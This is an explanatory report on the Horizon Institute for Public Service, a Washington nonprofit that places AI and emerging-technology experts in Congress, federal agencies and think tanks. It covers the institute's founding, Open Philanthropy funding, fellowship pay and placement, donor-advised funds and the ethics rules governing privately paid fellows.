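# The Horizon Institute for Public Service and its AI policy fellowship in Washington

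## What Horizon is, who founded it and how it has grown

The Horizon Institute for Public Service (Horizon) is a nonprofit in Washington, D.C., that trains people with expertise in artificial intelligence, biotechnology and other emerging technologies and helps them into careers in US public policy. Joan Gass and Remco Zwetsloot founded it in 2022. Its main program, the Horizon Fellowship, pays fellows to work full time for one or two years in a congressional office, a federal agency or a think tank. Horizon also runs workshops, a career website, individual coaching and a remote training program with grants. Its leaders say it takes no policy positions. Critics have doubted its neutrality since 2023, mainly because its initial funding came from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker with strong views about the dangers of AI.

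### The shortage of technical staff

Horizon's founders started it because they saw that few people in Congress and the federal agencies know AI well. In an interview for The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), Zwetsloot argued that society cannot leave governing technologies like AI to the companies that make them. He said government has to do part of the job, but struggles to do it without technical talent and independent expertise.

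Founders Pledge's undated evaluation, *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, reports that less than 1 percent of AI PhD graduates enter government. It attributes this to slow hiring, procedures that outsiders find hard to navigate, and pay far below the private sector's. It also quotes Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, saying that Congress "doesn't know what the hell it's doing" with AI. Founders Pledge recommends Horizon to donors, so it had some reason to make the gap in government AI expertise look wide. The PhD figure is also a rough measure of that gap, since few jobs in a congressional office require a doctorate.

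In October 2026, Irwin (2026) reported in *Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign Congress is...* that no member of the House of Representatives appeared to have a personal staffer who worked only on AI. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, was about to change that by hiring an AI fellow for the Congress that convenes in January 2027.

Moran told Irwin that every other office has someone who handles AI, but that this person also covers several other subjects. Most technical knowledge reaches members through committee staff, who write briefings that personal staff adapt to each member's priorities. The majority party hires most committee staff. Moran sits on none of the committees that matter most for major AI bills, and so has little claim to their experts' help.

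Irwin's count is also limited to people whom House members recruit themselves, so it would exclude fellows paid by an outside nonprofit and anyone in the Senate. This evidence suggests that House offices lack a person with the time to specialize. Horizon offers them one without adding to the office's payroll.

### Open Philanthropy and effective altruism

Open Philanthropy gets its money mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025, after Horizon's early years. Among other causes, it funds work to reduce catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a technology causes mass death or human extinction. It was interested in AI before the public was. The Chronicle of Philanthropy notes that it committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, five years before that company released ChatGPT.

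Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to find the most effective ways to do good. Some give to global health or farm animal welfare, while others prioritize catastrophic risks from AI, the part of the movement relevant to Horizon. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* describes effective altruists in general as believing that AI could have apocalyptic consequences without careful management, which is too broad a claim about such a varied group. The article is more accurate about the funder, since Moskovitz has publicly identified with the movement and Open Philanthropy has supported many other groups in it.

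The connection became contentious because Congress has limited time, and people who fear human extinction want it spent on different issues than people who fear biased algorithms or the loss of privacy. A funder with a known preference that pays for the staff who brief lawmakers might influence that choice even if nobody gives the staff instructions.

### From a trial to a separate nonprofit

Zwetsloot became convinced that AI might have a large effect on society while doing a political science PhD that had little to do with technology. Zwetsloot then spent a few months as a contractor at OpenAI before joining the team that launched the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. Jason Matheny, who now heads the RAND Corporation, founded CSET. Zwetsloot got to know the grantmaker Open Philanthropy because it was CSET's main funder.

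At CSET, Zwetsloot ran a team that studied the AI workforce, including how the government could get more engineers and scientists. In 2019, CSET had the same problem in its own hiring. Some applicants knew the technology very well but had never worked in policy, and Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that hiring them was "really risky". It was often easier to hire a policy person and teach them the basics of AI. Zwetsloot tried to advise the technical applicants and introduce them to people, but knew of very few programs to send them to. The fellowship grew out of that gap, and gives technical people training and a first job in policy so that cautious employers don't have to take that risk themselves.

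Zwetsloot had never run a nonprofit and had no tax-exempt organization to house the project. Open Philanthropy agreed to incubate it on a trial basis and provided almost $3 million for the 2022 class of fellows. One member of that first class helped run the Department of Health and Human Services' free COVID test and mask program, working in a new office that might otherwise have had trouble finding staff.

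Zwetsloot says that the project ran independently and that relations with Open Philanthropy were "really hands-off" from the beginning. Outsiders have little way to check this for the trial period, when Open Philanthropy housed and funded the project. After one cycle, Zwetsloot concluded that policy organizations wanted such people and that there were enough good candidates. He says the plan had always been to set up a separate nonprofit with Open Philanthropy as one of several funders.

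The tax records suggest that the separation happened around October 2022. According to Siviq's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which reproduces the filing for 2022, the new organization had two employees that year, Gass and Zwetsloot, and paid each of them $33,750, exactly three months' pay at $135,000 a year. Lucido's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* puts the pay of each at about $136,000 for 2023, so the two probably joined the payroll around October 2022. Horizon spent only $222,005 in that first year, most of it on the fellowship, where the work consisted of screening applicants. It also spent about $8,000 on written guides for people moving into policy from companies and universities.

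fundsforNGOs' *Horizon Institute for Public Service* (2026) dates the launch of operations to 2023, which fits: the legal entity came first and the full program followed. The Chronicle gives $2.66 million as Horizon's spending in its first year of independence. No calendar year in the filings matches that figure, and it probably covers twelve months that straddle two of them.

### Leaders and boards

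Gass brought experience in running organizations. The Org's directory entry, *Joan Gass*, lists degrees from Yale, Harvard's Kennedy School and Stanford's business school, and a consulting job at Bain and Company. Gass also co-founded an education nonprofit in Uganda and helped Bain open its office in Nigeria, according to the Good Food Institute's biography, *Joan Gass*.

Gass was also managing director of the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's central organizations. That job is a much more direct link to effective altruism than the Washington Examiner's evidence about Horizon's staff, which was that Zwetsloot and a senior program director had worked at CSET. The job does not show how Gass now chooses or advises fellows.

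Gass and Zwetsloot still led Horizon in June 2026, as co-executive directors, according to fundsforNGOs. In the filing for 2024, Zwetsloot was executive director and president, Gass was managing director and treasurer, and each was paid $175,000.

The governing board has changed more than the management. In 2022 its three voting members were the two founders and Helen Toner, who worked at CSET and was also on OpenAI's board at the time. The filing listed one of the three as independent. The 2023 filing lists seven officers and directors, five of them unpaid. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a profile drawn from the tax records, lists six for 2024: Gass, Zwetsloot, Josh Wentzel as secretary, and the directors Nick Allardice, Caroline Mehl and Andrew Weber. Toner is no longer listed. Grantable had no newer filing as of April 2026, so the board may have changed since.

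In two years, the founders went from holding two of three board seats to two of six. This makes outside supervision more plausible, although an unpaid director is not necessarily independent of an organization's funders. Horizon reported a conflict-of-interest policy as early as 2022. Every board member reviews and signs it each year, and Horizon also applies such policies when it selects fellows.

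Horizon also has an advisory board, which Founders Pledge calls bipartisan. Advisers of this kind normally lend their names and contacts but have no vote. The Washington Examiner reports that Matheny once sat on the board but gives no dates. RAND has hosted Horizon fellows, so his seat connected Horizon to the head of one of its host organizations (the offices and think tanks where fellows work).

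### Growth in staff, spending and programs

Horizon grew fastest between 2022 and 2023, when the number of employees rose from two to 11 and spending rose from a few hundred thousand dollars to several million. The figure of 11 comes from Cause IQ's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. Such counts can include fellows on Horizon's payroll as well as office staff; the 2024 filing lists one fellow among the better-paid employees.

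| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | $222,005 | $4,214,849 | $5,243,974 |
| Grants to other organizations | none | about $1.1 million | $147,000 |
| Assets at the end of the year | $11,807,526 | $11,895,280 | $20,024,961 |

Horizon's total spending rose 24 percent from 2023 to 2024, but spending on its own work rose more than 60 percent, from about $3.1 million to $5.1 million. The total rose less because Horizon cut its grants to other organizations. It gave away about $1.1 million in 2023, a figure calculated from the 86.5 percent fall in giving that Grantable reports for 2024. The recipients included the Federation of American Scientists and TechCongress, which places technologists in Congress. At the end of 2024, Horizon held enough to cover nearly four years of spending at that year's rate.

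Much of Horizon's newer activity is meant for people who will never be fellows. Zwetsloot acknowledged in 2023 that fellowships "are not a long-term solution by themselves", because government needs permanent, in-house expertise and the programs are too small for all the people and offices that might use them. By then Horizon had held a weekend in Washington with Brown University's Pandemic Center for students and professionals interested in biosecurity policy. It had also run a webinar series on policy work with the nonprofit SeedAI and an international affairs center at Texas A&M University's Bush School. Its staff gave talks on campuses and coached people one to one. Zwetsloot estimated that this work had reached a few hundred people in about a year. In late November 2023 Horizon opened its career website, which offers public guides to jobs in emerging technology policy.

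The workshops have since focused more on AI. Harvard FAS Career Services' *AI Innovation & Security Policy Workshop* (2026) advertised a three-day event in Washington from August 21 to 23, 2026, for people considering a career in AI policy. Horizon and the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank, hosted it and covered travel and lodging. Participants were to meet senior AI policy staff from the administration, Capitol Hill and think tanks. The 2025 workshop had 42 participants.

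Nearly 90 percent of workshop attendees reported more enthusiasm for a policy career afterward, according to La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 to attend Horizon's AI Innovation & Security Policy Workshop* (2026). That figure comes from an advertisement, and people who apply for such a weekend are already inclined toward policy work. Participants' later positions are better evidence. Participants from 2025 now work at or are affiliated with the American Enterprise Institute, the White House's science and technology office and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (the Commerce Department's AI testing office), among others. Still, nobody knows how many would have reached these positions without the workshop, and "affiliation" can mean much less than a job.

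The largest addition is the Career Accelerator, which began in April 2025. The part-time, remote program combines mentoring, training and help with job applications, and participants can get a career grant of up to $100,000. According to La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon's AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026), intended participants include mid-career professionals who need money and contacts to get through a transition of three to 12 months, academics who want to do policy projects alongside their research, and experienced policy staff who want to move into AI. The notice recommends the fellowship instead for people who mainly want a full-time placement of one or two years.

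The accelerator could soon reach more people each year than the workshops do. Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Program Director (Career Accelerator)*, a job notice with a February 2026 deadline, lists 45 participants in the second cohort and 15 approved grants. Horizon then aimed to run three or four cohorts a year, with 100 to 150 participants and more than $1 million in grants.

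## How the fellowship works, from application to placement

The fellowship takes fewer people than the Career Accelerator and requires much more of them. In early 2026 Horizon was training 35 fellows, its largest class so far, according to its job notice *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)* (2026). The process is slow. Anyone who wanted to start work in Washington in summer 2027 had to apply by August 30, 2026.

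### Selection and training

Horizon selects fellows through written questions, interviews, reference checks and a short paid work test, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career in Federal* (2026), which reposts Horizon's announcement for the 2027 class. Applicants need to know a technology well, but they can show this through coursework, a job, research, policy writing or serious self-study. They don't need policy experience. Past fellows include historians, lawyers and doctors as well as engineers. Horizon planned to make most of its offers for 2027 by the end of November 2026.

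The Horizon Institute for Public Service accepts few of its applicants. Its *Program Director (Talent)* (2026), another job notice, puts applications to the latest round at "well over 1,000". If those applications were for the 35 places in the 2026 class, Horizon accepted less than 3.5 percent. Staff judge candidates on their interest in policy work, how well they write and speak, what they know about the technology and which roles would suit them.

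These judgments leave Horizon a lot of discretion. By picking 35 people out of 1,000, it can shape the outlook of a class through selection alone, which is why its 2022 wording about applicants' interests matters in the later dispute over its neutrality.

Training for the 2027 class runs for about ten weeks, from January to March. It is part-time and online, so fellows can keep a job or finish a degree. They learn how the federal government works and practice writing memos and analyzing policy. At the end they spend a weekend in Washington, where they meet dozens of people who work on technology policy.

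Horizon also runs the training. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy in 2023 that it does not impart policy positions to fellows. Lessons in memo writing offer little opportunity to do so, but the choice of guest speakers offers more, because speakers may give a fellow who is new to policy a first idea of which problems are serious.

### Matching and placement

In April and May, each fellow chooses which host organizations to approach, and the hosts interview the fellows and decide whom they want. Horizon makes introductions, comments on applications and helps with interview preparation. Most fellows get several offers and pick one, according to the announcement.

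Zwetsloot said in 2023 that someone had compared Horizon's work to a dating app, though he added that there was more to it. Horizon's staff also help identify good matches and coordinate with hiring managers. Horizon can influence where fellows end up through the introductions it makes, but the fellow and host must both agree to the match.

Horizon starts paying a full-time salary only when the placement begins, usually in the summer. A fellow who trains but finds no host would get no salary from the program. The training is part-time, which reduces this financial risk because most people can keep their old job until they have a new one.

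Once the placement begins, the host supervises and directs all of the fellow's work. Horizon checks in occasionally to offer professional support and later helps with the search for a permanent job. Most placements last 12 months and may be followed by a second term. A fellow can spend the first year at a think tank and the second in Congress or a federal agency, or the reverse. Past hosts include the Departments of Commerce and State, the Senate Commerce Committee, the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

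Fellows' work varies a lot. Besides the fellow on the COVID test program, Zwetsloot has mentioned fellows who worked on auditing AI tools for equity, technology infrastructure in Africa and biotechnology research in Russia. Auditing AI for equity addresses a present harm, and critics say Open Philanthropy's network neglects such harms. But Zwetsloot chose these examples himself, in an interview that also raised the question of bias, so they show that fellows can work on such subjects but give little indication of how many do.

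### Tracks, levels and pay

Applicants choose one of three tracks: the executive branch, Congress or think tanks. Fellows on every track go through the same training and matching. Horizon also sorts them into three levels by experience, and the senior level is new for 2027.

| | Junior fellow | Fellow | Senior fellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical experience | Under 3 years, no PhD | 3 years or more, or a PhD | 12 years or more, including leadership |
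| Possible hosts | Think tanks only | Agencies, Congress, think tanks | Agencies, Congress, think tanks |
| First term | 6 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Base pay in 2023 | $70,000 | $105,000 | No such level |
| Base pay, 2026 class | $75,000 | $113,000 | No such level |
| Base pay, 2027 class | $78,000 | $130,000 | $190,000 or more |

Horizon's announcement gives no reason for keeping junior fellows out of government, but the six-month term is probably much of the reason. A new federal employee can wait months for access to systems and documents, and a small congressional office has little time to train a recent graduate. Think tanks are already used to taking on young research assistants.

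All fellows need the right to work in the United States, and Horizon does not sponsor visas. Its rules have allowed some international students to take think tank placements in the first year after they graduate. Permanent residents can apply, but fellows who are not citizens may be ineligible for placements that require a security clearance.

Base pay for regular fellows has risen 24 percent since 2023, mostly with the 2027 class. Junior pay has risen 11 percent. Every fellow in the 2027 class also gets $17,000 toward benefits, $3,000 for professional development and up to $3,000 for moving to Washington, so a regular fellow's package comes to at least $150,000.

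Horizon wants fellows to stay in public service, and Zwetsloot argued in 2023 that high pay would attract people who would not work for a government salary afterward. He also didn't want pay so low that it put good people off. The new senior level makes that balance harder to keep, because a senior fellow may start near the top of the General Schedule. That federal pay scale covers most white-collar civil servants and tops out a little below $200,000.

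### The AI Rapid Response Fellowship

In summer 2026 Horizon opened a faster program for people who already have relevant experience. It announced the program in a newsletter post, *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, in the same month that the White House issued an executive order on AI innovation and security and a memorandum on AI in national security. Officials had spent much of the spring deciding how to respond to Mythos, an Anthropic model whose cybersecurity abilities worried them.

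The directives gave new work to agencies that had few people to do it. The executive order put the Treasury Department, which had done very little on AI policy six months before, in charge of a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. It also gave several tasks to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which had lost about a third of its staff in a year. Horizon argued that some agencies had at most a handful of people working full time on AI, so even one more expert could make a real difference to an office. Horizon was recruiting for its own program at the time, but the staffing problem it describes is plausible.

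According to Ogar's *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)* (2026), the program accepts only US citizens and places them only in the executive branch, to work on AI security. Fellows typically have two to six or more years of relevant experience and earn $170,000 to $200,000 or more. Senior fellows typically have at least 10 to 15 years and earn $250,000 or more. Both groups also get a stipend for benefits. Applications closed on July 22, and the remaining steps were interviews, a short work test and reference checks. Placements last one year, according to fundsforNGOs' *Apply Now for AI Rapid Response Fellowship (US)* (2026).

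The pay is hard to reconcile with Zwetsloot's 2023 argument. Someone with three years of experience could earn at least $40,000 more here than as a regular fellow, and a senior fellow on $250,000 would have to take a large pay cut to move onto the General Schedule. Horizon seems to have prioritized speed. That makes some sense for this group, since Horizon encourages applications from people who have worked in government, and they already know what government pays.

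Security clearances cause longer delays. The National Security Agency and other intelligence agencies generally require a full clearance, which can take a year or more. For an applicant without one, the wait could be as long as the fellowship itself. Horizon therefore prefers candidates with a current or past clearance. Others could work where some of the work is unclassified, such as the Department of Energy, parts of Treasury or the Commerce Department's AI testing office.

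There appear to be no public reports of anyone placed through the program as of early December 2026. This is only weak evidence that nobody has started, because an office that works on AI security has little reason to announce a new fellow.

### TechCongress and the AAAS fellowships

Similar programs existed before Horizon's. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has sent scientists to work in government since 1973 through its Science and Technology Policy Fellowships, and TechCongress followed in 2015.

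| | Horizon Fellowship | TechCongress | AAAS fellowships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started | 2022 | 2015 | 1973 |
| Size | 35 in 2026 | 15 in 2026 | Over 200 a year in the early 2020s |
| Who can apply | People with expertise in an emerging technology, no set degree | Technologists | US citizens with a doctorate, or an engineering master's and three years of work |
| Where fellows work | Federal agencies, Congress, think tanks | Congress | Mostly federal agencies, also Congress and the courts |
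| Who pays | Horizon | TechCongress, from philanthropic grants | Host agencies, or scientific societies for most fellows in Congress |
| Training | About ten weeks, part-time, before matching | An orientation before work begins | An orientation of about two weeks |

Horizon differs most from AAAS in whom it admits. An engineer with a bachelor's degree and four years at a software company can apply to Horizon but not to AAAS. This matters for AI, where many capable people never did a doctorate. Horizon also covers fewer subjects, while AAAS takes scientists from almost any field.

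TechCongress is closer to Horizon in the people it looks for. According to TechCongress' *Where They're Serving*, its 2026 fellows have backgrounds ranging from defense technology and data science to climate resilience. They work for members and committees in the House and Senate and advise on AI, cybersecurity, data privacy, export controls and energy. Horizon's 2026 class was more than twice as large, but Horizon also places fellows in agencies and think tanks, so it does not necessarily have more people in Congress.

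TechCongress has also tried to expand into agencies. Its *AI Security Fellowship* describes a program for federal offices that had to carry out President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Applications have closed, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Horizon's rapid response program similarly depends on presidential directives, which a later president could change just as easily.

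All three fellowships are small compared with US Tech Force, a federal program that started in 2025 and is recruiting about 1,000 technology specialists for temporary tours in agencies. Under the 2026 executive order, it must recruit more people for cybersecurity. If it succeeds, agencies will have less need for fellows from a nonprofit. Congress and think tanks will get no direct help from it, since Tech Force places people only in agencies.

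### Placement and retention

Horizon reports that almost every fellow finds a host. In January 2026 it gave the placement rate as 100 percent, but by July its announcement for the 2027 class said "nearly 100%." The 2026 class went through matching in between, so the most likely explanation is that one or two of its members did not find a host or dropped out.

A match rate this high shows that Horizon chooses people whom hosts want, prepares them well, or both. It is weaker evidence of how much hosts value the fellows, because hosts don't pay for them and so have little reason to refuse them. Hosts probably value fellows somewhat, since they have to supervise them and find them desks. A better test would be how many hosts later hire their fellows with their own money.

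Horizon gives two different counts of its fellows in one of its January 2026 job notices. It says that more than 80 fellows had received full-time placements since 2022, but also that the fellowship has helped more than 100 experts fill roles in think tanks, Congress and agencies. The two figures are consistent only if the larger one includes members of the 2026 class, who were still in training.

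The claims about what happens after the fellowship have become more modest over time:

- Founders Pledge wrote that every fellow who had finished was still in policy or public service. Its evaluation names Antony Blinken as secretary of state, so it probably dates from before late January 2025. Horizon had placed just over 50 fellows by then.
- In its call for the 2026 class, the Horizon Institute for Public Service also gave a figure of 100 percent, but this one counted people who had gone on to graduate programs.
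- In January 2026 it said that "a large majority" of alumni stayed in policy and public service.
- The announcement for the 2027 class says that over 90 percent of alumni moved into full-time roles in policy and government.

Some decline is normal as a program gets older and more people have had time to leave. The definitions also changed, so these figures can't show how large the decline was. The latest figure counts people who moved into a policy job after the fellowship, some of whom may have since left. "Policy" also includes think tanks, and it could include a job in a company's government affairs office, which would do little to ease the shortage of experts inside government.

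Even a perfect retention figure would not show that the fellowship caused these careers. Horizon picks people who want to work in policy and are willing to accept government salaries. Many might have found policy jobs anyway, perhaps a year or two later. Measuring the fellowship's effect would require comparing fellows with similar people who did not become fellows. If 60 percent of that comparison group also ended up in policy, the fellowship would have changed the careers of roughly a third of its alumni, and if only 10 percent did, it would have changed the careers of most alumni.

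Founders Pledge interviewed several current and former fellows, as well as several other people who work in US policy. All the fellows said Horizon had meaningfully affected their decision to enter public service, and all planned to stay. Their answers about that decision are some evidence of Horizon's effect, and are more useful than a retention rate because they address what the fellows would have done otherwise. But people are not very good at judging that about themselves, and fellows have reason to be grateful to a program that paid them and found them a job. Founders Pledge wrote that it was too early to evaluate the effect on careers with confidence.

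Horizon has the records to better test the fellowship's effect by comparing fellows with the finalists it narrowly rejected, who are probably very similar. But Horizon tries to direct strong candidates who narrowly miss one program toward another, such as a workshop or the accelerator. The comparison would therefore measure what the fellowship adds to Horizon's other help, and would probably understate what it adds for someone who gets no help. With about 35 fellows a year, Horizon would also need to combine several classes to detect anything but a large effect.

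## Who pays for the fellows, and the rules that allow it

Philanthropic donors pay for the fellows, so host organizations get them for free. In January 2022, Open Philanthropy recommended $2,869,940 for the first class of 15 fellows, or about $191,000 per fellow. The money went to the fellows, some of their hosts, and other program costs. Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, lists the same grant in *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)*. It pays many of the grants that Open Philanthropy recommends.

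Ten of those 15 fellows worked at think tanks and research centers, three in federal agencies and two in the Senate. None of the money passed through Horizon, which had no assets at the start of 2022.

### The launch grants

Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy in 2023 that Open Philanthropy also gave Horizon "launch grants". These funded Horizon for a while, but it then had to raise money from many sources. Grantable lists two grants that fit this description, $11,837,990 from Good Ventures for general support and $100,000 from the Open Philanthropy Action Fund.

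Horizon almost certainly received the money from the Good Ventures grant in 2022. Its tax return for that year, which Siviq reproduces, shows contributions of $11,937,990, exactly the sum of the two grants. Grantable dates the Good Ventures grant to 2023, but Horizon's total revenue that year was $4,351,283, too little to include the grant.

The public copy of the return omits donors' names, but other figures in it support the match. Charities like Horizon must report how much their large donors gave above a threshold of 2 percent of total support. For Horizon in 2022, the threshold was about $238,760 and the reported excess was $11,599,230. A single donor who gave $11,837,990 would produce exactly that excess. Horizon also had $11.8 million in cash at the end of December 2022, so it had already received the money.

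The later date probably comes from the foundation's accounting year. Good Ventures Foundation's *Return of Private Foundation* covers July 2022 to June 2023 and shows assets of $5.86 billion. GrantExec's *Good Ventures Foundation* lists the Horizon grant next to the same asset figure. For comparison, it also lists $17.89 million to Georgetown University for CSET and $10.50 million to RAND, which received less than Horizon.

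The launch grants were more than Horizon spent in its first three calendar years combined. It had $11.7 million left at the end of 2022 and spent about $9.5 million over the next two years, so it could have run its programs through 2024 without another donor. Good Ventures gave the money as general support, so Horizon could decide how to use it.

Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) reports that Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, would not say how much the group had spent on fellows since the first $3 million, calling the number "in flux". Zwetsloot did not answer when asked what share of Horizon's funding came from Open Philanthropy. Tax records now show that the two launch grants made up about 75 percent of all contributions to Horizon through the end of 2023, and about 42 percent through the end of 2024. Both figures are minimums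 for those funders' share, since they could have given more in ways that hide the donor's name.

Outsiders could not easily work this out at the time. Cause IQ did not add the Good Ventures grant to its profile of Horizon until August 2024, ten months after the article.

### Other donors and a gap in the records

Grantable lists 13 grants to Horizon from 2022 to 2024, worth about $30.1 million:

| Source | Amount | Year listed |
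|---|---|---|
| Good Ventures | $11,837,990 | 2023 |
| National Philanthropic Trust* | $7,527,232 | 2024 |
| Silicon Valley Community Foundation* | $6,451,344 | 2022 |
| Vanguard Charitable* | $3,398,603 | 2024 |
| Daffy Charitable Fund* | $300,000 | 2024 |
| The Guardian of Angels Foundation | $250,000 | 2023 and 2024 |
| Giving What We Can USA | $104,741 | 2024 |
| Open Philanthropy Action Fund | $100,000 | 2022 |
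| David and Lucile Packard Foundation | $75,000 | 2024 |
| Maurice Amado Foundation | $25,000 | 2023 and 2024 |
| Morgan Stanley Global Impact Funding Trust* | $5,000 | 2023 |

*Sponsor of donor-advised funds.

The total is probably too high. Horizon's own figures put its contributions over the three years at about $28.4 million at most: $11.9 million in 2022, $3.9 million in 2023 and up to $12.6 million in 2024. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation's gift is the one that doesn't fit these figures. The two launch grants already account for all the contributions Horizon reported for 2022, and the gift is larger than all of its contributions in 2023.

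Spreading the gift over later years doesn't solve the problem either. Grantable's list leaves about $3.8 million of Horizon's contributions in 2023 and $1 million in 2024 without a named source, for a total of about $4.8 million, which is less than $6.45 million. Some of the gift may have gone to a different project or appeared twice in the data, but the filings don't show whether either happened.

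Grantable lists nothing after 2024, and it warns that filings appear late. Horizon's costs have certainly risen since then. At the 2026 rates for regular fellows, 35 people would cost up to $4.6 million a year in pay, health support and professional development, not far below Horizon's total spending in 2024. Its savings could have paid for some of the increase.

### Donor-advised funds

The five sponsors marked in the table gave about $17.7 million, or 59 percent of the listed total. Without the doubtful Silicon Valley gift, their share is 48 percent. Their share of Horizon's contributions was highest in 2024, at about 89 percent.

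A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity called a sponsor. Daffy, one of these sponsors, explains how it works on its donation page for Horizon. The donor makes an irrevocable gift to Daffy's charitable fund and then recommends that Daffy pass the money to Horizon. Legally, the gift to Horizon comes from Daffy. The sponsor's tax return lists this payment but does not have to link it to the person who recommended it.

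Wealthy people use these accounts for ordinary reasons, including an immediate tax deduction and less paperwork, so using one is not evidence that a donor is trying to hide something. Horizon may know who the donors are, because sponsors usually pass on the name unless the donor asks them not to. But the public cannot tell whether the $11.2 million given through these accounts in 2024 came from dozens of people or from one.

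The filings contain no evidence that Moskovitz and Tuna gave to Horizon through donor-advised funds, but they don't rule it out. Good Ventures reported that it made no payments in its 2022–23 accounting year to donor-advised funds that it or its insiders advised. The foundation's money is therefore unlikely to have reached Horizon through such a fund that year, but the report doesn't cover personal accounts or later years.

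Tax law gives Horizon another reason to want gifts from donor-advised funds. A charity of its type normally needs to get about a third of its support from the public, measured over five years, though a looser test can allow as little as 10 percent. Gifts from one private donor count as public support only up to 2 percent of total support, but gifts from sponsors of donor-advised funds have generally counted in full, even if one rich person recommended them all. By this measure, 2.8 percent of Horizon's support in 2022 was public. New charities get five years before the test applies.

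### Fundraising policy

The Chronicle named two other supporters in 2023, the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund and the Maurice Amado Foundation. The Lonsdale fund is not in Grantable's list. Families often give donor-advised funds names like this, so its gift may be part of a sponsor's total, but the amount is not public. Apart from Open Philanthropy's network and the sponsors, the donors named in the list gave about $455,000, or 1.5 percent of the total. One of them, Giving What We Can, is an effective altruism group that encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity.

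Horizon's fundraising policy states that the organization works independently of its donors. Zwetsloot said Horizon will not accept money from donors who appear to want to use the fellowship to influence specific policy outcomes. Horizon also takes no money from governments or companies, according to fundsforNGOs, so AI companies cannot sponsor fellows through it directly.

This policy would stop a donor from having fellows promote a particular bill. It is less useful against a donor who wants Washington to focus more on a certain kind of risk, since the choice of fellows alone can serve that aim. Open Philanthropy's *Technology Policy Fellowship*, the call for applications to the 2023 class, described managing the long-term effects of emerging technologies as one of its top priorities and said Open Philanthropy was excited to help people "interested in our priority areas" gain policy experience.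 Horizon could accept money given for that purpose without breaking its rule.

### Horizon's grants to other fellowships

Horizon has also given money to programs that look like its competitors. Cause IQ's profile, based on the 2023 tax return, lists grants of $543,982 to the Federation of American Scientists, $240,000 to TechCongress and $150,000 to AAAS. Four smaller grants totaled roughly $155,000.

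The first two grants are labeled "Fellowship Grant" and may have paid for Horizon's own fellows. In its call for the 2023 class, Open Philanthropy said that an unnamed "institutional partner" would help train the congressional fellows during three weeks of full-time classes in Washington. The partner had already placed dozens of people, which is also true of TechCongress. The $240,000 equals two fellows' salaries and health stipends at 2023 rates. This doesn't prove that TechCongress was the partner, and Horizon could just have wanted to support a similar program.

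Horizon made only two grants in 2024, and Grantable lists a fellow on Horizon's payroll that year who earned $120,956. Horizon may therefore have started to employ more fellows directly once it had the staff to do so.

### Rules for fellows in federal agencies

Section 209 of title 18 of the US Code normally makes it a crime for executive branch employees to take outside pay for doing their government jobs. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 (IPA) allows an exception. The Partnership for Public Service's *IPA Agency and Candidate Guidebook* (2024) describes the law as a talent exchange meant to build partnerships between the federal government and state and local governments. Standard IPA agreements place someone from an outside institution in a federal agency.

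In an IPA assignment, the agency can appoint the person temporarily or take them "on detail". Someone on detail remains an employee of the outside organization, which can keep paying the salary. The agency may reimburse all of it, some of it or none. An assignment can last two years and be extended for up to two more, so the longest Horizon placement fits within the first two years. The agency, the outside organization and the employee sign a written agreement.

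State, local and tribal governments, universities and federally funded research centers can take part. A nonprofit like Horizon has to qualify as an "other organization", which means that one of its principal functions must be to offer advisory, research, educational, development or related services to governments or to universities concerned with public management. A federal agency must certify that it does. On its tax return, Horizon says its purpose is to help people gain experience with government work and to help the government find expertise in emerging technology, which makes a reasonable case for certification.

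The requirements for the individual are harder to meet. Federal regulations (part 334 of title 5) require people from outside government to have worked at least 90 days in a career position at the organization that sends them. Horizon starts paying fellows a full-time salary only when their placements begin, and a one-year fellowship is not obviously a career position. Some agency fellows may therefore have gone through another organization or received a different kind of appointment. The grant to the Federation of American Scientists could have paid for such an arrangement, but the tax records do not show which route any fellow took.

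People on IPA details have to follow most of the ethics laws that apply to federal employees. Section 208 of title 18 bars them from working on a particular matter that would affect their own finances or those of a spouse, minor child or outside employer. A fellow employed by Horizon could not help an agency decide whether to give Horizon a contract. A fellow who owned shares in an AI company, or was negotiating for a job there, might also have to stay out of decisions that affected it.

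Section 208 does not normally cover the financial interests of people who fund a fellow's employer. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic, but a fellow does not work for Moskovitz, so that investment alone would not disqualify the fellow from working on AI rules. Section 208 also covers only financial interests, so a donor's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe does not count.

### Rules for fellows in Congress

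The 1970 Act does not appear to cover the offices where congressional fellows usually work, although Politico wrote that it lets nonprofits pay fellows on Capitol Hill as well as in agencies. The Act's definition of a federal agency, in section 3371 of title 5, covers executive agencies, military departments, the courts and some bodies that support Congress, such as the Library of Congress and the Congressional Budget Office. The Office of Personnel Management can add similar bodies. The definition does not name the House, the Senate, their committees or members' personal offices.

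The House and Senate set their own terms for privately paid fellows, so the mistake does not mean the placements are illegal. But sections 208 and 209 do not cover congressional staff, so different safeguards apply.

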